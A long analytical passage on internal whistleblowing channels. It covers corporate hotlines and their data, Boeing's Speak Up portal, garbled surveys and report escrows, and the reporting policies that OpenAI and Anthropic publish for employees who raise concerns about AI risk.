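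Companies also have a financial reason to run a hotline. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, notes that American courts can cut a company's fine for a crime by as much as 95% if the company had an effective compliance programme at the time, and a hotline counts towards having one. Regulators have seldom checked whether the hotlines work. A 2019 European Union directive requires organisations with 50 or more staff to set up internal reporting channels, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre.

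### From the caller to the board

Suppose an inspector believes her factory is shipping cracked brackets and calls the number in the company's code of conduct. The person who answers probably works for an outside operator. Soltes found that more than 90% of the companies he studied used one, and some AI companies now do too. The call-taker types up her account, reads it back to her, and gives her a PIN.

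The operator passes the report to the company, which sends it to the department best placed to handle it, such as internal audit, human resources or workplace safety. If the investigators want to know which brackets she means, they can leave a question in the operator's system, and she can log in with her PIN and answer without giving her name. Investigators can't question the writer of an unsigned letter this way, but the system helps only if she logs back in. The audit committee oversees complaints about the accounts, but her report about brackets may reach directors only as part of a total in a periodic summary.

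Information can get lost before it reaches the company's investigators. When Soltes tried reporting by telephone, the quality of the written report depended so much on who took the call that he switched to using only web forms and e-mail. The company's own investigators, not the operator, decide whether the brackets are cracked, and its managers decide whether to stop shipping them.

### Whether anyone answers

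To find out whether hotlines work, Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, sent messages to nearly 250 companies drawn at random from the S&P 500 and S&P MidCap 400. Each company was to receive four messages over two months, about possible bribery, financial manipulation, harassment and discrimination. He wrote them as requests for advice about something that might be wrong, partly so that no company would start a costly investigation. The bribery message described a city council member who wanted to use the company's car park for his child's school and might later vote on the company's zoning applications.

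One company in five had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected telephone line, a web link that led nowhere, or an e-mail address that bounced. At one company, the employee who answered the hotline told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offered to take his report anonymously. Another company's anonymous e-mail address accepted messages only from identifiable company accounts.

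Companies that received a message usually replied. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), the published version of the study, reported that about 10% did not respond promptly. Most replies asked for more information. Only 46 companies gave a direct answer about the car park, and they split almost evenly between yes and no.

The sample probably makes hotlines look better than they typically are, because large companies are more likely to have staff dedicated to running them. Soltes also did not answer the companies' follow-up questions, so he could see whether they replied but not whether they would have solved the problem. He cites an account by an audit manager at ADT, a home security company, whose hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. Before 2014, nobody there had investigated them adequately. Callers had reported one scheme at least seven times over two years, and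 it cost the company more than $100,000. The manager thought investigating the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

A hotline that nobody acts on can do harm if it reassures outsiders. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on reporting channels in organisations that punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, and warns that such channels may create a false impression of compliance.

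### More reports and fewer lawsuits

Pilots, railways and hospitals all struggled to tell whether a rise in reports was good news. Stubben and Welch (2020) studied this question for companies in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, using nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data covered some 15 years and came from NAVEX, which sells hotlines. Companies whose staff used the hotline more had fewer lawsuits and government fines and paid less for them. They were also more profitable relative to their assets, according to an interview with Welch published by JD Supra, a legal news site.

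In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, a summary for Columbia Law School's blog, Stubben and Welch (2018) compare two families with teenagers. They expect the family whose teenager brings problems to the dinner table to cope better. They conclude that a high number of reports is a sign of managers trying to deal with problems early.

The analogy also shows why the link between more reports and fewer lawsuits may not be causal. A teenager who talks to her parents at dinner probably has parents who listened to her before, and they would handle trouble better even without those talks. Likewise, a well-run company may avoid lawsuits because its managers are competent and fair, and its staff may report more for the same reason. Telling the staff of a badly run company to use the hotline more might then change little. Still, the study makes it hard to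 treat a high number of reports as proof of a bad company, which is useful to a compliance officer whose board has just seen the number rise.

It offers less help with warnings about technology. Lawsuits and fines mostly follow harm that somebody has noticed, and few people use hotlines to report product dangers. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. Only 0.69% of them concerned product quality and safety, and another 6.6% concerned health and safety at work. Most of the rest concerned subjects such as personnel matters, conflicts of interest and privacy.

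### How anonymous reports fare

At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, 55% of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026) reports a similar 56% among its own clients. The anonymous share of all reports in NAVEX's data is lower, because the largest organisations receive proportionally fewer anonymous reports. Both companies sell hotlines and have an interest in presenting them as busy and useful, though NAVEX also publishes figures unfavourable to its product.

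One of these is the substantiation rate, the share of reports that investigators found to be at least partly correct. At the median organisation it was 50% for named reports and about 34% for anonymous ones. The true gap may be wider, because NAVEX leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information. Investigators are more likely to lack information when they cannot find the person who made the report.

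However, people also report different things when they hide their names. The figures below are for all organisations combined.

| Subject of report, 2025 | Anonymous | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
| Data privacy | 8% | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 18% | 69% |
| Health and safety | 30% | 64% |
| Harassment | 41% | 45% |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
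| Retaliation | 31% | 16% |

Anonymous reporters tend to write about subjects that are harder to prove. An investigator can inspect a cracked bracket, but a discrimination complaint often comes down to one person's word against another's. Part of the gap between named and anonymous reports would therefore remain even if investigators treated both the same way. NAVEX does not compare named and anonymous reports on the same subject, so its figures don't show how large that part is.

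Differences between channels also suggest that anonymity is not the whole explanation. Web reports were more often anonymous than telephone reports (71% against 50% at the median organisation), yet investigators substantiated a larger share of them (39% against 33%). Perhaps people describe a problem more precisely when they type it themselves, which would fit Soltes's trouble with telephone operators.

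A substantiation rate also depends on the company's willingness to find against itself. The 16% rate for retaliation complaints may mean that most were mistaken, that managers who punish reporters seldom leave proof, or that investigators did not want to accuse those managers. Whatever the reason, employees may be reluctant to speak up if they see that retaliation complaints rarely succeed.

When investigators substantiated a report, the most common result was discipline, in about a third of cases. Only about 7% led to a review or change of policy. Hotlines grew out of a law about accounting fraud, where the task is to find the culprit. They are a poor fit for an engineer who thinks a design is unsafe but has nobody to accuse. The railways' peer review teams looked for causes, so they were better suited to that kind of warning.

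### The case against offering anonymity

In a Harvard Business Review article quoted in Ombuds Blog's *HBR Article Poses Questions for Ombuds* (2016), James Detert and Ethan Burris argue that companies should not rely on anonymous channels. Detert also worked with Amy Edmondson to study unspoken beliefs about speaking up. He and Burris say that offering anonymity draws attention to the risk of speaking up, because people infer that they would need it. An anonymous report can also set off a hunt for its author, and problems are harder to fix when nobody can discuss them openly with the person who noticed them.

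The evidence for the last point is fairly good. At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system after filing, so any questions investigators had for the rest went unanswered. Still, about a third of anonymous reports proved at least partly correct, and anonymous reports took only a few days longer to close than named ones. A company that refused anonymous reports would lose some of these findings, because some of the reporters would not come forward under their own names.

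Attempts to identify the reporter are also a real danger, but mainly where the company can succeed. The caller ID and company e-mail accounts that Soltes came across would have identified reporters without a search. An outside operator prevents that, but a manager may still recognize the reporter from the report itself if only two people were in the room. Some researchers have proposed mixing random answers with real reports so that a manager could not be sure who had reported.

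The claim that offering anonymity signals danger is harder to support. At the median organisation, 45% of reports included a name even though anonymity was available, so the offer evidently does not frighten everyone. Employees who are afraid have probably learned to be from what happened to colleagues, and removing the anonymous option would not reassure them. Soltes found that 33 of the companies (13%) discouraged anonymity in their codes of conduct, often just by encouraging people to identify themselves. These companies tended to have had more legal violations recently. The likelihood of such wording was 10% for a company with one violation and 17% for a company with three. This does not show that the wording caused misconduct or that the companies wanted to hide it, but a request for names is at least no sign that giving one is safe.

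### Speak Up at Boeing

Boeing launched an online reporting portal called Speak Up in 2019, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Employees could use it to report concerns about product safety, workplace safety, ethics and production quality. In 2020 Congress ordered an outside review of the company's safety culture, and the FAA appointed a panel that included specialists from NASA, airlines, unions and universities.

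The panel began work in March 2023. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, analysed seven surveys, and held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, found that employees did not trust Speak Up to keep them anonymous. Many did not understand which of Boeing's several reporting systems to use, or when, and they preferred to talk to their managers instead.

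The panel does not say how many employees distrusted the portal. It may also have heard less criticism than there was. Some interviewees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, and if the briefings had any effect, they probably made people more guarded.

The distrust was reasonable, because managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline could also investigate safety reports, including those from their own part of the company. The panel told Boeing to make investigations independent enough for employees to trust, and to improve the portal's anonymity and explain it better. Boeing may have added to the confusion by promising confidential reporting through the portal, while employees were judging whether it was anonymous.

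Boeing also failed to tell people consistently what had come of their reports. A company can give this feedback through a portal without knowing who is reading. Boeing's slogan, "Seek, Speak & Listen", was meant to encourage people to raise concerns, but the panel noticed plenty of attention to speaking and little or none to seeking or listening.

### Engineers who act for the regulator

More than 1,000 Boeing employees had a particular need for protection. Boeing pays them, but the FAA lets them approve designs, inspect parts and witness tests on its behalf. When one of them refuses to approve something, the company loses money and knows who refused, so an anonymous portal cannot help much.

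Boeing had made some changes to protect these employees. It moved the office that oversees their work away from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it created an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser they could take concerns to. The panel thought these changes reduced the opportunities for retaliation but did not remove them, because managers could still affect an engineer's salary or place on the list for temporary layoffs. Some of these employees said that after they raised concerns about interference, their leaders treated them differently or they received new assignments they had not asked for.

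A company can discourage engineers from raising concerns without dismissing anyone who does. A manager can move an engineer to another project for many ordinary reasons, so an engineer who is moved after objecting would struggle to prove that the objection was the cause. To find out whether its protections worked, Boeing would have to spend several years tracking what happened to engineers who objected. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of how well its changes were working, and Boeing provided none.

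### Talking to the manager

The employees' preference for raising concerns with their managers fits Detert and Burris's view that open conversation is better than an anonymous form. NAVEX's data give this view some support. Reports made by routes other than web and telephone, generally in person, were almost never anonymous, and investigators substantiated 60% of them.

At Boeing, though, the panel could not verify that anyone recorded these conversations or followed them up systematically. If three mechanics on different shifts told three managers about the same loose fitting, each manager might treat it as a small local matter, and nobody would connect the reports. The panel therefore asked Boeing to document and track concerns that employees raised informally. Employees could still talk to someone who knows the work, but the record would depend on managers writing down concerns they might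 not want to hear.

The panel also recommended that every Boeing site have an Aviation Safety Action Program, a kind of reporting channel that airlines use. Boeing already had one in Washington state with the machinists' union and the FAA. With the union and the regulator on the review committee, a manager could not suppress a report without the others knowing, and employees would not have to rely on Boeing alone to keep its promise not to punish them.

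### After the door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024, as the FAA-appointed expert panel was finishing its work, a door plug, which covers an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Members of the panel testified to a Senate committee that April. *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*, Rosenblatt's article for the Seattle Times, reported their conclusion that employees feared retaliation and doubted that their suggestions would change anything. About 95% of employees did not know who Boeing's chief safety officer was.

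Rosenblatt also reported Boeing's reply that reports through Speak Up had risen by 500% in the last year. That period began well before the accident, and the increase is hard to interpret without the starting number. If the portal received 20 reports in the first year, 120 in the second would still be very few for a company of Boeing's size.

Stubben and Welch compared companies over many years, so their findings don't establish that the increase at Boeing was good news. A sudden rise at one company after a frightening and widely publicised accident could have several causes. Employees may have come to trust the portal, heard of it for the first time, or become worried enough to use it despite their distrust. Managers may also have started telling people to enter concerns they would previously have mentioned in conversation, in which case Boeing would have had better records but no more warnings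 than before.

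## Garbled surveys and reports held in escrow

Hiding an employee's name does little to protect her if only she and one colleague could have seen the problem. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, give the example of two police officers on patrol. If one misbehaves and a complaint follows, he knows his partner made it. They think this helps explain why Kaplan and colleagues had found that stronger promises of anonymity did little to make people more willing to report.

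Two designs are meant to protect people in this position. Hard garbling adds false complaints to the real ones at random, so nobody can be sure that a particular person complained. With an information escrow, a third party holds each report and releases it only on a set condition, usually that a second person has reported the same thing.

### Making a threat expensive

Suppose a regulator inspects factories only after a complaint. A manager is falsifying test results, and only one technician knows. He tells her that he will end her career if inspectors ever turn up. An inspection would prove that she had complained, so she keeps quiet and no inspectors come. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, intimidation is easy because the manager never has to carry out a threat that works.

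If the regulator also inspects some factories that nobody has complained about, a manager who keeps to his threat will sometimes have to punish a technician who stayed silent, and he might lose a good worker or face a lawsuit. The threat also deters her less, because silence no longer guarantees that she will escape punishment. To keep her quiet, he has to threaten something worse, which would do him even more harm to carry out.

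The technician's safety therefore depends on how much a complaint raises the chance of an inspection. Chassang and Padró i Miquel give an example with invented numbers, in which the manager gains 5 from misconduct and loses 10 if inspectors come. Their formulas imply that he will silence her if a complaint makes an inspection more than about 9.7 times as likely. To prevent this, a regulator that followed up every complaint would have to inspect at least 10% of the other factories.

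The cheapest policy that prevents misconduct in this example is to follow up half of the complaints and inspect about 5% of the other factories. Ignoring half of the complaints might be tolerable for petty bribery, but a regulator could not do that with warnings about cracked pressure vessels, so it would need the larger number of random inspections.

Real regulators do not know what a manager gains or what a technician fears. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest adding random inspections until complaints start to arrive, then increasing random and complaint-triggered inspections in proportion until complaints fall. Random inspections burden honest factories and give cover to people who complain out of malice.

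Chassang and Padró i Miquel illustrate the idea with one real case. Until about 2004, the Financial Reporting Review Panel, which checked the accounts of British listed companies, investigated only after a complaint. It then also began investigating 180 to 270 companies a year on its own initiative. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year between 1999 and 2004 to 50 a year between 2005 and 2011. A company's auditor is often best placed to complain, and under the old policy the company could easily guess who had complained. But accounting standards were changing across Europe at the same time, and they call the case only suggestive.

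### Who adds the noise

A survey can protect people in a similar way. In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed randomised response. In one version, each respondent secretly rolls a die. Anyone who rolls a one or a two answers "yes" whatever the truth, and everyone else answers honestly. A manager who sees a "yes" cannot tell whether it came from the die. Researchers can still estimate how many people's true answer is "yes", because they know that about a third were told to say it regardless.

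However, a frightened respondent who rolls a one and has nothing to report can ignore the die and say "no" to stay out of trouble. Once enough people do this, a "yes" nearly always means a real complaint, and the method no longer protects the people who have one. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that respondents often disobey the instructions in this way.

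Chassang and Zehnder (2019), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, predicted that randomised response would work no better than asking directly. They tested this in a laboratory with students in Lausanne, with 720 participants in 36 sessions (*Data and Code for: Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, Chassang and Zehnder, 2024). Hard garbling did better than direct questions, as expected, but randomised response also did much better than predicted. When participants in further sessions could learn from other people's experience, their behaviour moved towards the prediction. This matters for a reporting channel that runs for years, since colleagues have plenty of time to learn that saying "no" is safest.

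In hard garbling, a computer records every "yes" as "yes" and changes a random share of the "no" answers to "yes", so the respondent has no instruction to disobey. But she has to trust the surveyors to do this and not to reveal her original answer. In a one-off survey by strangers, she may have good reason to prefer the die, which she controls herself.

### A trial in two garment factories

Boudreau and colleagues tested hard garbling outside the laboratory with the help of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. In 2021, interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers from two of its factories outside working hours. About four in five were women, and on average the workers had fewer than seven years of schooling. The interviewers asked whether their line supervisor had threatened them, physically harassed them or sexually harassed them in the past year. For each kind of harassment, the interviewers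 read out a list of examples, and workers answered "yes" if any had happened to them, without having to specify which.

The researchers randomly assigned workers to nine groups, which received different combinations of three measures:

- **Hard garbling.** The interviewer explained the method and said that the system would record at least one answer in five as "yes".
- **Rapport-building.** The interviewer first chatted with the worker about subjects such as family and hobbies, following a prepared script.
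- **Removing team identifiers.** The interviewer did not ask for the worker's production team or the name of her supervisor.

The control group received none of these.

| | Threats | Physical harassment | Sexual harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in the control group | 9.9% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Increase with hard garbling, in percentage points | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| The same increase, relative to the control group | 45% | 290% | 271% |
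| Estimated rate among all workers with garbling | 13.5% | 5.7% | 7.7% |
| Estimated share of workers who had told the company | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

All three increases from garbling were statistically significant. The 290% and 271% increases are less precise than they look, because the control group had only about 400 workers, of whom about six reported physical harassment and seven reported sexual harassment. Across all the groups asked directly, the rates were 1.9% and 2.8%. By that comparison, garbling still roughly tripled reporting.

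The bottom row comes from workers who reported harassment when asked directly and were then asked whether they had already used one of the company's own channels. Compared with the garbled estimates, it suggests that those channels had picked up between about a sixth and a quarter of the harassment. The hospitals in the Inspector General's 2012 study did about as badly. In Bangladesh, though, fear seems to explain much more of the underreporting, since workers reported more once they had some protection.

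Neither rapport-building nor removing team identifiers had a statistically significant effect on its own. Rapport-building may have helped with women and put off men, who were talking to female interviewers they did not know, but the difference could be chance. Leaving out the team name might have reassured few people because the company had supplied the workers' telephone numbers, so a worker could reasonably assume the caller already knew who she was. Both measures showed some sign of helping when combined with garbling, which depends on trust in the interviewer. The combined effect was clearly larger than the separate effects added together only for threats.

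Boudreau and colleagues checked whether workers were responding to the interviewers' assurance that the system made it "safe to report an issue", rather than to the garbling itself. They asked everyone a fourth sensitive question directly, about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. Workers in the garbling groups were no more likely than the others to answer "yes", so the assurance does not seem to have made them more open in general. About 9% had failed at least one question testing their understanding of the method. When the researchers counted all of those workers' answers as "no", the effects shrank slightly but remained significant.

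These checks are fairly convincing, but they cannot establish that the extra reports were true. The researchers assumed that no worker falsely accused a supervisor. They did look for one motive for false accusations, that workers might hope to take their supervisor's job. Workers with enough schooling to be promoted did not respond to garbling more consistently than the others.

*Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, 2026) describes a larger follow-up, planned for 5,377 workers at several factories. It compares a higher garbling rate with a lower one, which should help show whether workers respond to the amount of protection or only to the promise of it. The registry entry, last updated in January 2026, gives no results. The researchers expect garbling to make no difference to answers to a question about fatal accidents, presumably because a death at work is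 hard to hide and mentioning it exposes nobody.

### What a recorded complaint is worth

Let *p* be the share of people who really answer "yes", and *g* the share of "no" answers that the computer changes. The share of recorded complaints, *q*, is then

*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*g*

Suppose 1,000 people take part, 6% answer "yes", and the garbling rate is 20%. The computer records the 60 real complaints and adds 188 false ones (20% of the other 940), for a total of 248, or 24.8% of participants. About 24% of the recorded complaints are real. If 1% of people answer "yes", 10 of the 208 recorded complaints are real, or about 5%.

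The researchers know *g*, so they can rearrange the formula to recover the real rate:

*p* = (*q* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

In the first example this gives (0.248 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.06, or 6%. The result is the share of people who reported a problem, which may still be lower than the share who had one.

In practice, the computer will not change exactly 20% of the answers if it decides each one separately. With 1,000 people, this adds a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. An estimate of 6% would still show a problem, but an estimate of 1% would be indistinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues reduced the error by choosing in advance two people in every ten whose answers the computer would record as "yes" whatever they said. Fixing the number exactly reduces the margin for the 6% estimate to about 0.7 points.

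The same arithmetic limits what an employer can do about any one complaint. *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (VoxDev, 2023) suggests that a recorded complaint might justify sending a supervisor on a training course or reviewing his work more thoroughly. Dismissing him would require further investigation, because many supervisors with recorded complaints have done nothing wrong.

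For the clothing company, the overall estimates were more useful than the individual complaints. In 72% of the teams, at least one worker reported threats, and in 40%, at least one reported sexual harassment. The company could hardly fire that many supervisors, and the researchers suggested that it focus on changing their behaviour, according to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*.

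A warning about technology may come from only one person. Suppose a company asks 20 engineers whether they know of a serious fault in a product, and one of them does. If the computer separately changes each "no" to a "yes" with a 20% chance, the company would record 4.8 complaints on average, compared with 4 if nobody knew of a fault. The number would routinely vary by about two either way, so the company would learn almost nothing from it.

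Fixing the number of false complaints helps here too. If the computer picks exactly four engineers in advance, a fifth complaint proves that at least one is real. When one engineer has a warning to report, this happens 80% of the time. In the other 20%, she is one of the four already picked, and her answer changes nothing. When a fifth complaint appears, the company knows that somebody is worried but has only a one-in-five chance of guessing who. If the results leak, her manager may learn as much, and Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the number gives respondents less protection.

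The company would still not know what the fault was. A "yes" only answers a question written in advance, and it is easier to write one about harassment than about a fault nobody has thought of. The company could ask for details, but those could identify the engineer. It could instead review all of the team's work, which might reveal a falsified test but would probably miss a subtle mistake that only one specialist understands.

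Garbling seems better suited to measuring how much a company's other channels miss. A company could ask all its engineers whether they had kept a serious safety concern to themselves in the past year. If an estimated 15% had, the company would know that its hotline was failing, much as patient records revealed the gaps in hospital reporting. Publishing the figure might also reduce pluralistic ignorance among the engineers.

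### Waiting for a second report

A report held in an information escrow can describe the problem in full, unlike a garbled "yes" in a survey. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed the idea in 2012. Callisto, an escrow for survivors of sexual assault, matches reports that name the same person. A woman can record an assault without starting a complaint at once. If someone else names the same man, neither of them has to be the first to accuse him.

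Escrow addresses a fear that anonymity often can't remove. Even if the man works out who reported him, he faces two accusers, and others will find it harder to dismiss both as liars or troublemakers. The accounts may also be more credible because each woman wrote hers without seeing the other's. But each woman has to trust the third party to keep her report sealed, and nobody investigates until a match appears.

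The delay matters more if most reports never find a match, which Boudreau and colleagues think is likely. In teams where one worker reported sexual harassment, they estimated only an 8% chance that a second did too. The figure was 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. They conclude that escrows are unlikely to help when victims are this isolated, and that an employer who waits for several victims to come forward would miss most cases.

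These figures may exaggerate the isolation, however, because they are based on an average of about seven interviews per team, while the teams averaged 53 workers. If 7.7% of a whole team had been sexually harassed, about four people would be victims, though not necessarily of the same supervisor. An escrow open to everyone might therefore find more matches than the survey suggests, if most victims used it.

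An escrow that waits for two reports releases warnings as often as open reporting only if witnesses are more willing to file with it. Suppose two people know about a danger and each has a 20% chance of reporting it openly, independently of the other. The chance that at least one does so is 36%. For the escrow to match that, each would have to be 60% likely to file, because it needs both reports. With five witnesses, open reporting at 20% each gives a 67% chance of at least one report, and the escrow nearly matches that if each witness is 40% likely to file. With only one witness, the escrow never releases the report.

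The last case is a serious problem for warnings about technology. The first person to notice a fault may be the only one with the expertise to recognise it, and an escrow that waits for confirmation will hold her report until someone else understands the fault or an accident reveals it. She may also feel she has done her duty by filing and stop looking for other ways to raise the alarm.

Technical reports are harder to match as well. The garment workers' survey and Callisto both concern the behaviour of people, who can be identified by name. But one engineer might describe a problem as a software error and another might describe the same problem as a faulty sensor, and a computer comparing their reports might not match them. An expert could, as analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System do, but those analysts don't have to wait for a match before sending an alert.

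An escrow for dangerous technology would need a way to release a report that has no match. The engineer could choose a date after which the third party must pass it on, or the third party could ask her permission to release it early if the danger seemed urgent. Either rule would let a lone warning through, but she would then risk being the only person to complain, which the escrow was meant to prevent.

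## Reporting channels inside AI companies

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), a joint letter about the technology's dangers. Six of them withheld their names. The signatories asked companies for an anonymous way to report risks and for freedom to criticise their employers in public. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published rules for reporting anonymously. Yet the employees whose warnings drew the most attention in 2026 signed them and posted them publicly.

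### The demand for a right to warn

The signatories' first complaint was that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be causing the problem. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had gone further. In a 2024 letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman, two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, cited revelations that OpenAI had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in employees' contracts. Employees who criticised the company at any time after leaving stood to lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

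The signatories also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them much, because those laws concentrate on illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested benefits.
2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to reach its board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
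3. It will let them raise such concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth principle came with a concession. Once an adequate anonymous process existed, the signatories accepted that employees should try it before going public.

OpenAI opened an anonymous channel, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, two months before the letter, according to the announcement of its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). But the signatories wanted a channel that also led outside the company and whose anonymity could be verified. They did not explain how anyone would verify it. Outside specialists could, for example, inspect the software and publish what they find, so that employees need not rely on their employer's word.

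Six of the eight signatories who had left their companies gave their names. Of the five who still worked at theirs, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name, and the four OpenAI employees stayed anonymous. Thirteen people are too few to prove much, but the difference points towards fear of the employer, since a false alarm can embarrass former employees as much as current ones. The signatories themselves wrote that some of them feared retaliation because of earlier cases in the industry.

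### Reporting a worry at OpenAI

OpenAI published its reporting policy in October 2024, before any other frontier company, and replaced the three-page document with a much longer one in January 2026. The new *Raising Concerns Policy* separates misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or a deliberate breach of the company's AI rules, from "AI Safety Concerns". The second category covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples include gaps in testing before a launch and new risks from a model's growing abilities.

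Suppose an engineer thinks that the planned tests would miss a dangerous ability in a new model. OpenAI would prefer her to discuss it with colleagues during normal work. It says that judging such a concern takes a lot of context. This is reasonable, and Rocha's argument for photographing Columbia's wing also needed a conversation between specialists. If she is uncomfortable with that, or if discussion doesn't resolve her concern, she can write to the Integrity Line anonymously. OpenAI promises that it cannot use the line's metadata to identify her, and its staff can send her questions through the same system.

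OpenAI's Compliance team reads a report with help from subject experts. The team may decide that the right people are already dealing with the question, or pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The review is meant to establish whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. OpenAI states that it is not a formal investigation.

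The second half of that test matters a great deal. The NASA managers who dismissed the requests for pictures of Columbia had the authority to decide, so a reviewer who checked only that would have found nothing wrong. A reviewer who also asked what they knew about the damage might have ordered the pictures. The engineer at OpenAI would therefore do well to say what information is missing, as well as that she disagrees. The policy does not address the risk that her argument will identify her. Few people may understand the test she is worried about, and if the reviewers consult one of them as an expert, he may recognise the argument as hers.

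OpenAI gives timeframes for responding to reports of misconduct, but not to safety concerns. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two working days and normally gives an update within 30 days. In some cases, such as harassment or retaliation, it may also check on the reporter about a month after the investigation closes. For safety concerns, OpenAI promises only to follow up and to tell the reporter when the review has ended. An employee who reports a colleague for padding his expenses therefore gets a firmer commitment than one who thinks a model is dangerous. The second employee could get the same timeframes by reporting that someone deliberately broke a safety rule, but this would turn a disagreement about testing into an accusation against a colleague.

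OpenAI forbids retaliation and defines it more broadly than most of the protections described so far. The definition includes "a pattern of intentionally isolating you", which is close to the quiet exclusion that Milliken and colleagues describe, but it excludes honest feedback and performance management. An engineer who received a poor review a few months after objecting to a launch would have to show that the review was not honest. The Boeing engineers whose managers moved them to new work were in a similar position.

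Employees may also go to regulators, the police or Congress without telling OpenAI first, but the policy lists leaks to the media as an example of misconduct. OpenAI acknowledges in an appendix that European Union law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as imminent danger or a company's failure to act on an earlier report. For employees not covered by that law, the policy contains nothing like the fourth principle of the 2024 letter. The policy also does not offer a way to report concerns to an independent expert organisation.

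### Anthropic's narrower channel

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises people inside AI companies and campaigns for the companies to publish their reporting rules, describes the policy in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The policy covers only suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Other misconduct falls under separate policies, which Anthropic had not published.

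| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What people may report | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that the technology could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services to the company | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners |
| Anonymous tool | Integrity Line | A system supplied by NAVEX |
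| Who receives the report | The Compliance team | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report concerns that officer |
| Protection from punishment | A ban on retaliation, including deliberate isolation | A statement that the law protects internal reports of breaches, on a basis that AIWI found unclear |
| Checks on the channel itself | None in the policy | A promise of monitoring and of internal and external reviews |

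An advantage of limiting an anonymous channel to breaches is that the reporter's identity matters little. If an employee writes that Anthropic skipped a test it had committed to running, an investigator can compare the commitment with the records. But if she writes that the commitment itself is too weak, there is no breach to investigate. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, a web page updated in July 2026, lists two other routes for safety concerns: an emergency alert system and a general forum for suggesting improvements. The company promises confidentiality protections but describes only the channel for breaches as anonymous. It also doesn't say who can read the forum. If all staff can, a worried employee would at least learn whether others agreed with her.

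The definition of a breach also changes whenever Anthropic rewrites its commitments, as it did in February 2026. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. Employees have to know which version applies, and if the company drops a commitment, they can no longer report anyone for ignoring it. Anthropic also has a second framework, written partly to comply with a California law, which covers some risks, including attacks on computer systems, that are not in the voluntary policy's list of thresholds. As the company describes it, the anonymous channel would not cover a breach of that second framework alone.

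The Responsible Scaling Officer is an awkward person to receive these reports, since many of them would question a policy he is supposed to look after. Sending complaints about him to the president solves only part of the problem. An employee may not know whose decision she is challenging, and the officer and the president are both senior executives of a company with a commercial interest in releasing its models.

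AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first frontier company to publish such a policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. This is a little generous, because Anthropic published its framework for the California law in the same month, and AIWI had been campaigning since July. Anthropic had announced the channel before it published the policy, in *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*. One commenter there suggested that a company unwilling to publish its rules could show them to an outside auditor, who would then publish an opinion. Another asked about anonymous reports to governments.

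### What the ratings measure

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published only fragments of their reporting policies, or nothing at all, by January 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, has asked companies about their policies for its AI Safety Index. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (July 2025), xAI explained that it kept its policy private because it applied only to xAI employees. Most companies' reporting policies, including public ones, also apply only to their own employees.

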